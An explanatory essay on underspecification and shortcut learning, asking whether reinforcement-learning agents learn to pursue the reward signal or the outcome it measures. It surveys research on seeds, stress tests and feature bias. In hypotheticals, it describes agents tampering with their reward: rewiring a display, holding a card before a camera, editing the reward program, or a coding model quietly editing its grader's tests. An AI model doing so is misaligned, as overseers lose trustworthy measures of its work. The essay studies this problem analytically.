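# Underspecification and shortcut learning as evidence on whether trained agents pursue the reward signal or the outcome it measures

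## How can two different goals fit the same training data?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives a number, the reward, which the designers intend to be high when the agent achieves something they care about, such as a cured patient or a room with the trash put away. Training makes the behavior that led to high rewards more likely. An agent that has become good at earning reward may have learned to pursue that outcome, or it may have learned to pursue the reward itself. Its behavior looks the same either way as long as the two rise and fall together.

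An *outcome goal* is a learned disposition to bring about the state of the world that the designers meant the reward to measure. A *signal goal* is a learned disposition to bring about the reward itself, or the sensor reading or approval that produces it. The difference has no practical effect until the agent finds a way to raise the reward without bringing about the intended outcome, when the effect can be very large. We can't tell from training scores which goal an agent has learned. Machine learning researchers had already encountered this kind of ambiguity in simpler programs that sort pictures or sentences, and most of the terms for describing it come from that work.

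### Learning from labels

In *supervised learning*, a program receives examples paired with the right answers, or labels, such as a million photographs each marked as showing a dog or not. The program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. To find out whether it has learned anything beyond those particular photographs, engineers split the data at random before training, train on one part, and test on the part they held out. A program that only memorized its training photographs will fail the test.

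Because the data is split at random, the training and held-out sets come from the same source and share the same accidental patterns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good held-out score as assurance of average performance on future data from that source. That assurance does not cover a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and the ones the program encounters later.

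In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also pass the held-out test, because its pictures had the same layout. The network learned the position rule, so it did no better than random guessing on new pictures where position no longer indicated the answer.

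A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right answer. The network went by position because of its *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learning procedure to one solution over another that fits the data equally well. The network's design is part of that bias. This one was fully connected, with every unit in a layer linked to every unit in the next, so it could treat each spot in the picture separately. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors all over the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have ruled out the position shortcut. Trained on the same pictures and labels, it would have learned a different rule.

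### Learning from reward

An agent in reinforcement learning gets no list of right answers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the cycle that most of the algorithms share: the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a single number, the reward. The mapping from states to actions is the agent's *policy*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the aim as finding the policy π with the highest expected total reward from a starting state $s_0$:

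$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. $R$ only assigns a number to a state and an action, and no term in the formula represents what that number measures.

Algorithms search for this maximum in different ways. A policy gradient method works out which small change to the weights would raise expected reward, then makes that change. The calculation uses the reward, but the policy need not receive it as an input. A model-based method learns to predict the results of actions, including how much reward they bring, and uses those predictions to work out a policy. A model-based agent therefore has something like an explicit guess about where reward comes from, which a policy gradient agent may lack. If a policy gradient agent has a goal at all, that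 goal is in the habits that past updates have built up.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* traces the underlying problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a succession of patients so as to cure the most. Thompson's reward was the cure, but a computer can only receive a record of it, such as an entry somebody typed into a hospital record after reading a test result. An error in the test, the reading or the typing can make that entry wrong about the patient.

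### A box, a camera and a card

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from observations can never separate the reward message from what the message refers to. If a large reward arrives whenever something about the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that.

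Their running example, as The Conversation presents it, is a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 measuring how well the world is going. A camera points at the box, and the agent picks actions to make the number go up. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the magic assumes away the difficulty of measuring how good the world is. If something still goes wrong, the cause can't be a badly chosen measure.

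For an agent built from a neural network, the chain from the world to the agent has five links:

outcome → displayed number → camera reading → stored reward → weight update

The state of the world determines the number on the box. The camera photographs it, and a text-recognition program turns the photograph back into a number. A wire carries that number to the computer's memory, where it counts as the reward. The training algorithm then uses the stored reward to change the agent's weights. This is the only step at which training changes the agent, so the earlier steps affect it only through the stored number.

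Suppose training consists of four rounds.

| What the agent does | State of the world | Displayed number | Camera reading | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Helps to distribute a vaccine | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Gives bad advice about a dam | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Corrects the advice | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

"Improve the world" fits every reward in the last column. So does "raise the displayed number", and so does "raise the reading". A little algebra shows how complete the tie is. Let the agent predict reward as a weighted sum of the three quantities, with $w$ for the state of the world, $d$ for the display and $m$ for the camera reading:

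$$\hat r = a\,w + b\,d + c\,m$$

In every round $w = d = m$, so the prediction is $(a+b+c)\,w$, and any three weights that add up to 1 fit the record without error. The agent could put all the weight on the world, all of it on the camera, or split it between them. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Here there are three unknowns and one equation. A million more rounds of the same sort would not add a second equation, and neither would a held-out test, because its rounds would have the same three equal columns.

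Now put the agent in a situation that training never contained. The world stands at 0.55, and three actions are open.

| Action | State of the world | Displayed number | Camera reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to distribute a second vaccine | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rewire the display to show 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hold a card with "1.00" on it before the camera | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

An agent whose goal is to improve the world distributes the vaccine. An agent that pursues the displayed number rewires the display, and one that pursues the reading holds up the card. For the card, the weighted sum above is $0.55 + 0.45c$, so agents with the same perfect record can expect anything from 0.55 to 1.00, depending on the weight $c$ they give the camera.

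The rewired display differs from the original example, in which the magic box is always right by definition. An agent can raise the number on such a box only by improving the world, so the only distinction left is between pursuing what the box shows and pursuing what the camera sees. Real instruments can be wrong, so an agent that pursues what a real display shows has a signal goal.

The details of the card don't matter much. In a variant from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent earns reward when its camera detects a human smile, and it glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. Other candidate goals lie further along the chain. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen mentions the number that goes down the wire and the value in a memory cell, each of which matches the past rewards as well as the camera reading does. *Reward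 Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that alters the program that computes its reward, or that program's output. Its real-life parallel is the 1954 work of Olds and Milner, who put an electrode into the pleasure center of rats' brains to increase "reward" directly.

The same chain applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Murphy covers several sources of reward for them, including automatic checks of the answer and models of human or AI judgment. The *grader* is whatever process does the scoring. For a model that writes software, the outcome is a program that does its job, the grader's tests correspond to the box and the camera, and a quiet edit to the tests corresponds to the card.

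### What breaks the tie

A goal can fit the training data without being part of the causal chain from the outcome to the reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines an agent that gets reward if and only if it reaches a target object, which is also the only red object present. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the target and for reaching red things. Turner uses this example against the common assumption that training on reward must produce an agent that pursues reward. The same reasoning applies equally to the more reassuring assumption that it must produce an agent that pursues what the designers intended.

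Different theories of AI motivation can also fit the same training behavior. Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, some expect a patchwork of habits that depend on context, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that these predictions share the justification that each kind of AI would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

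When the data fit more than one goal, inductive bias by definition determines which one an agent learns, but this explains nothing until we know which solutions real training procedures tend to produce. Two lines of research provide evidence about that. Research on underspecification has found that training runs differing only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, can produce models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently under new conditions. Research on shortcut learning has found that networks often rely on features that are easy to use but fail elsewhere, as position did in the stars and moons example.

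If goals behave like underspecified models, two agents from the same training process could end up with different goals, more or less by chance. If they behave like shortcuts, training should consistently favor whichever goal is easier to learn. In the box and camera example, Cohen and his co-authors argue, given several assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced agent would experiment with something like putting the card in front of the camera and come to favor the camera's reading over the number on the box. However, most of the evidence on underspecification and shortcuts comes from programs that label things rather than pursue goals, so whether the findings carry over to agents still needs to be tested.

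A policy can also score well without representing any of these goals. Turner describes an agent, trained to put trash away, whose network might contain rules like "if the trash detector is active near the center of view, grab". Such a rule refers neither to a clean room nor to reward. Cohen grants in the Hear This Idea interview that some narrow tasks may not require reasoning about what to accomplish, but holds that an agent that keeps meeting new tasks will need it. Even an agent made of simple rules can be classified by its choices. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, regardless of what it represents internally. Outcome goals and signal goals are dispositions in the same sense, and an experimenter can look for them by giving the agent a card and a camera and watching what it does.

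## How differently do equally accurate models behave?

The same kind of test works on programs that label things, and researchers have used it to measure how far equally accurate models differ.

### Many solutions with one score

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of a *predictor*, a trained function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a guess at its label $y$. The *risk* of a predictor is its average error on the training distribution $P$, the source of both the training and the held-out data:

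$$\mathcal{R}_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the guess gets further from the label. A held-out test estimates this risk. Of the predictors that a given network design can express, D'Amour and colleagues call the set of those with close to the lowest possible risk $\mathcal{F}^*$. A training pipeline (the model design, the data and the training procedure together) is *underspecified* if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

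Models in the set can disagree on inputs that $P$ rarely or never produces, because such inputs contribute almost nothing to the risk. Even if one model works just as the designers hoped, a pipeline that selects only on held-out performance can't distinguish it from the others, so which model it returns is arbitrary.

Their simplest example has two unknowns and one equation. A standard model of epidemics uses a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days. Early in an outbreak almost everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early case counts reveal this rate and nothing else. Suppose it is 0.2 a day:

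$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}=0.2$$

Any pair of values that satisfies the equation fits the counts. In the model, the share of the population infected at the peak is then $1-(1+\ln \beta D)/\beta D$.

| Infectious period $D$ | Transmission rate $\beta$ | Early growth per day | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 days | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 20 days | 0.25 | 0.2 | 48% |

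D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent, which works by small corrections and is also used to train neural networks. The forecast depended on the starting value they chose for $D$, though that choice had no bearing on the epidemic. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using outside information, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

### Stress tests and random seeds

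Researchers use *stress tests* to find out which member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ a pipeline has returned. These tests evaluate a model on inputs chosen to show differences that ordinary held-out testing cannot. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds. A stratified test divides the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the model's scores across them. A shifted test measures average performance on inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred photographs. A contrastive test changes one thing about a single input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Holding a card in front of the camera is a contrastive test because the reading changes while the state of the world stays at 0.55.

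They retrain the same pipeline several times, changing something that ought not to matter, usually the *random seed*. The seed is the starting number for the computer's random number generator, and it determines things like the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. They first confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal. Then they check how widely the stress test scores vary, whether the held-out score predicts them, and whether the differences are systematic or could be sampling noise.

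Several of the models were first *pretrained* on a large general dataset and then *fine-tuned*, which means trained for a shorter time to adapt them to a particular task. The table gives some of the results ("SD" is the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points).

| Task | Copies | Held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, SD 0.1 | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, SD 2.4 |
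| The same, with a larger pretrained network (BiT) | 30 | 86.2% correct, SD 0.1 | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct, SD 1.9 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |

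The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 copies was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary test images. Other changes mattered much less, with an SD of only 0.3 points for altered brightness. The larger network was trained on far more data and was more accurate on every test, yet its copies still varied. D'Amour and colleagues also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Some of that increase is expected, because accuracy fell to 26% on ObjectNet and two copies can give different wrong answers to the same image. But the copies also differed in accuracy on ObjectNet by more than randomly scattered errors would produce.

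In the language tasks, the stress test measured reliance on gender stereotypes. A model rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and the researchers compared the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in the profession. The difference tracked that share closely in some copies of the model and only loosely in others. Held-out accuracy was only weakly correlated with how closely a copy tracked it, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08 in the two tasks, so a model did not need the stereotype to be accurate.

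The medical imaging results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. For two of the copies, the relation between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same on all four familiar camera types but clearly different on the fifth. For a model that classifies skin conditions, the variation within one skin type looked systematic (p = 0.03), but sampling noise could account for the variation within another (p = 0.29).

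The example closest to the problem of outcomes and signals is a model that predicts sudden kidney injury from hospital records. It can rely on the patient's physiology or on the hospital's habits, such as the time of day when staff order a blood test. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three kinds of network unit. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that are not directly relevant to the diagnosis. For the hours from midnight to 6 a.m., the gap between the best and worst version grew from 1.2 to 2.0 points on their accuracy measure. The increase is modest, and much of the gap comes from the choice of unit. Among versions with the same kind of unit, the gap between seeds grew for two of the three kinds and shrank for the third.

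Individual decisions differed more than the averages. When the researchers moved records from those early hours to the evening and removed the extra tests, one model withdrew 1,700 of its warnings and another, identical except for its random seed, withdrew 1,663. Both models withdrew the same warning in only 646 cases.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The widest spread comes from an experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

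Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out sentences. Pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies answered 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly and another 526 incorrectly.

The stress test, called HANS, contains sentence pairs on which a crude rule gives the wrong answer. One such rule is that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second's words, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies scored between 0% and 66% on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, where random guessing would give 50%. On another type of sentence, they scored between 4% and 76%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training problem has many "equally attractive" local minima, places where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, and that small chance differences determine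 which one training reaches.

Later work suggests that the copies follow distinct strategies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 copies by their scores on the word-overlap sentences, and the groups almost exactly matched separate basins, or valleys, of the loss. Copies in one group made some use of grammar, while those in the other treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words.

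D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained a larger BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Performance on HANS again varied widely, and it differed systematically between pretraining seeds.

A spread between copies can also be an artifact of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution, so most of the apparent difference between runs came from the particular examples in the test. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the difference was real. Noise of this size can't explain a range from 0% to 66%, but it is a reason to be careful with the smaller spreads in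 medical imaging. In that field, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to the statistical test of whether one model beats another, because copies of one model can differ significantly.

### Searching for the other solutions

Changing the seed finds only the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ that ordinary training happens to reach. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately search for the rest by training several models at once on the same data and penalizing them for relying on the same features.

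The penalty uses each model's *input gradient*, which records how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in each part of the input. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ it is

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\,\nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

This penalty is zero when the two models' gradients are at right angles. The small change to a picture that most affects the first model's output then has almost no effect on the second's. But the models can satisfy this penalty by each relying on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary.

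They tried the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the correct label. In each of four tests, only one picture did. Eight models trained in the ordinary way all relied on the digit. Even the best scored 99.8% when the digit was informative and about 50%, no better than guessing, when it was not. Of the eight models trained with the two penalties and then fine-tuned, one scored 91% from the house number, another 81% from the clothing and another 67% from the vehicle.

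However, the digit and the vehicle do not allow equal accuracy on the collages. Even networks trained specifically to use the vehicle reached only 69%, so a network that relied on the vehicle alone would do worse on ordinary held-out collages than one that relied on the digit.

A second experiment used microscope images of tissue, some with tumors, from several hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept the internal features of a trained network and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy on images from a new hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. Their method produced classifiers with a wide range of accuracies, so agreement between seeds is weak evidence that the data allow only one solution. The best classifiers averaged 82.5% after further refinement. The researchers could not tell from accuracy on the original hospitals which classifiers would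 do well at the new one, so they had to choose the best using labeled images from the new hospital.

### Ties and conflicts

In all of these cases a model fails under new conditions, but it may do so for either of two reasons. The failure is *underspecified* if a good solution was available that fitted the training data just as well as the bad one:

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f_{\text{good}})\approx\mathcal{R}_P(f_{\text{bad}})$$

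It is *structural* if the bad solution really fits the training data better:

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f_{\text{good}})>\mathcal{R}_P(f_{\text{bad}})$$

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate a structural failure with a skin cancer diagnosis network that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous. They may have used information missing from the photograph, so the ink could improve predictions beyond what the lesion alone allowed. The most accurate predictor on those photographs has to use the ink. In a clinic, the network is supposed to help the doctor reach a judgment, so there may be no ink yet. More photographs from the same source wouldn't help, because the ink would be just as informative in them.

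The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the solutions tie, designers can rule out the bad one without lowering held-out accuracy. If they conflict, ruling out the bad one lowers the held-out score, and a pipeline that selects on that score will select it again. A structural conflict also tends to make every copy fail in the same way, so wide variation between seeds suggests a tie. Close agreement between seeds is weaker evidence of a conflict, since the tissue classifiers agreed closely with each other even though better solutions were available.

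Removing the suspect feature and checking the score is therefore more informative than counting seeds. In the kidney case, D'Amour and colleagues trained one model without the time of day. It scored 0.368 on the held-out test, against 0.346 to 0.366 for the models that had the time, so the models didn't need the time to score this well. But a small add-on could still recover the time of day from the model's internal state with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the record are correlated with it.

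Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison on a larger scale in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. Their models predict survival ten years after treatment from the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. They used a survey of five clinicians to help identify nine features, including age and tumor stage, for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival if all else stays the same. They then trained a model built from decision trees with and without this constraint.

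When trained on about 68,000 patients, both versions scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every survivor above every patient who died. But at some points the unconstrained version predicted better survival as the disease got worse. Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraint improved accuracy for the two smallest sets and made no difference for the larger ones. The gap between the two versions' predictions narrowed with more data, then leveled off above zero. The clinicians' expectations could be wrong about some patients, but the accuracy scores were no reason to reject them.

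### Differences that appear after further training

Models can also behave alike at one stage of training and diverge at the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave coordinates, so a model had to learn something like a map to do well.

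Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. During fine-tuning, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The stress test mixed the two groups. Final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, and after fine-tuning the median model got 89% of ordinary held-out questions right. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that did best on mixed questions, so the loss was little help in choosing a model. For most models, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

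They traced the difference to the models' internal maps. When they trained two poor models to reproduce the internal states of a very good one, accuracy on mixed questions rose from about 7% to 28% in one and 27% in the other. Training the poor models to reproduce the good one's outputs brought those outputs closer together but did not produce a similar gain in accuracy. These are tiny models in an artificial world, but Yang and Park found a similar benefit from copying internal states in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

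### Goals as members of the near-optimal set

In the box and camera example, every set of weights with $a+b+c=1$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}^*$. If goals behave like the features in these experiments, different seeds should lead to different values of $c$, the weight on the camera reading. Choosing the agent with the highest training reward would not help, because they would all earn the same reward. One reassuring stress test would not be enough either, because D'Amour and colleagues treat the result as a fact about the one trained model tested, not about the training method.

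Yang and Park's results suggest that some of this variation could already be present before reward training begins, in models that seem to behave much the same. Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents are needed to show whether their goals actually vary with the seed. The prediction that they do applies only while pursuing the signal and pursuing the outcome earn equal reward. If training includes rounds in which the signal rises but the outcome does not improve, an agent that pursues the signal earns more reward, and the failure becomes structural.

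Underspecification does not predict which goal will be more common. The near-optimal set shows what training could produce, but not how often it produces each member. In the BERT experiments, the 100 copies varied widely, but they were not spread evenly between good and bad solutions. On sentences where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, they averaged 28%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. On one type, in which "the senators were helped by the managers" should not imply "the senators helped the managers", no copy scored above 4%, and chance differences between runs can't explain a failure that all 100 share.

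## Which features do networks use when several would do?

When every copy of a model fails in the same way, training seems to favor one solution over the others. Researchers who study *shortcut learning* try to identify that solution. A *shortcut feature* is a property of the input that works in training but fails elsewhere, as position did for the stars and moons. The *core feature* is the one the designers want the model to use.

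Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes cows on grassland but not on a beach. Most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so the background predicted the label well. Relying on the background can also make a network detect animals that aren't there, as when it labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

### A scan classifier that recognized the hospital

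The other well-known case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a mixed test set from these two sources, where guessing would again score 0.5.

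A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test set. Within a single hospital, where the source of the image is no help, it scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which supplied none of the training images.

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own. This shows that the images contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, they made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia was equally common overall in each set, and the sets differed only in how the cases were split between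 the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Score on new images from both | Score on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but this gain did not carry over to the Indiana images. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the gap between the last two columns is large in every unbalanced set.

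This failure is structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because using the hospital as a feature improved the held-out score. We therefore can't learn from it whether networks favor some features for reasons other than how well they predict. To find out, researchers need data in which they can separately control how well each feature predicts the label and how easy it is to use.

### Predictivity and availability

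In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets whose features vary in *predictivity* and *availability*. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature.

Each of their examples belongs to a class, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and has two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign, so the predictivity of feature $i$ is

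$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

A larger $\mu$ moves the two bell curves farther apart and raises the predictivity, which is 0.85 when $\mu$ is 1.04 and 0.9 when $\mu$ is 1.28. Within each class, the two features have a correlation of 0.6.

The network never receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers, $x$, that mixes them:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

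Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1 in the 100-dimensional space. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the feature's *amplification*. Raising it makes the feature larger in the input but adds no information, because anyone who knew the two directions could recover both hidden numbers exactly at any amplification. Hermann and colleagues also vary availability by *nesting*, which means passing a feature through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input. A model has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

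Some use of the shortcut feature is reasonable, because it carries information too. The researchers therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They give both of them 900 test points that cover all combinations of the two features, and calculate

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

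where $n$ is the number of test points and $\hat y_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on the class the model chooses. Reliance is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut feature, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The *shortcut bias* is the difference between the two models:

$$\text{bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Suppose the shortcut feature has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9. The optimal rule then gives $z_c$ about two and a half times the weight of $z_s$, regardless of amplification. A network that gave the two features equal weight would have a reliance of 0 but a positive bias.

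### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 examples, keeping the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and averaging ten runs for each setting. When the shortcut feature was equally predictive, the networks favored whichever feature was more amplified. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, they favored it even if it was less predictive than the core feature.

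The bias also depended on the network's design. With the shortcut feature amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit's output, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without this step, the network is a linear model, which just takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Removing the step nearly eliminated the bias, and a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to bring it back. A theoretical analysis of an idealized network in the same paper supports the same conclusion. As expected, networks relied more on the less deeply nested feature when both features were equally amplified, though this result rests on only three runs per setting.

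An amplification ratio of 64 is extreme, so it matters whether ordinary differences between features are also enough to bias a network. In an image version of the experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, each colored according to the value of one feature. A feature's availability was the number of pixels its shape covered. When both shapes were equally predictive, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as the circle grew. Once the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased toward the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

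Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which could help explain the cow on the beach. Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. The type of bird matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, and the researchers varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy fell on pictures where bird and background disagreed, and it fell much further than the optimal classifier's. The researchers then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the scene or removing the background's color. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird, although the background was as predictive as before. The same happened when they retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ordinary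 photographs.

### Ignoring a better feature

Networks can also ignore a feature completely. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. Their simplest feature requires one cut, because its values are positive for one class and negative for the other. A "5-slab" feature requires four, because the classes alternate across five stretches of the number line. Either feature alone can classify every example correctly.

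Researchers trained networks on examples made of one simple feature and 49 more complex "slab" features. They then shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. One type of network ignored as many as 249 slab features in favor of one simple feature. Yet networks were able to learn the slab features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples.

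Image networks did the same on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. Four standard networks relied entirely on the digit, though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The features in these experiments were equally predictive. Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature worse, so that it allowed only 95% accuracy while each of the slab features (now with seven stretches) still allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on held-out data, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks had learned the less accurate solution, even though Shah and colleagues searched over training settings, such as the step size, and selected on the held-out score.

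Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar trade-off in a different setting. They trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract. The other half contained a hard feature based on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, so neither input alone helps predict the label. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The networks relied on it when the easy feature was a poor predictor, but when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, they relied on that instead. However, they had only 256 training examples, and might have relied more on the hard feature if they had been given more.

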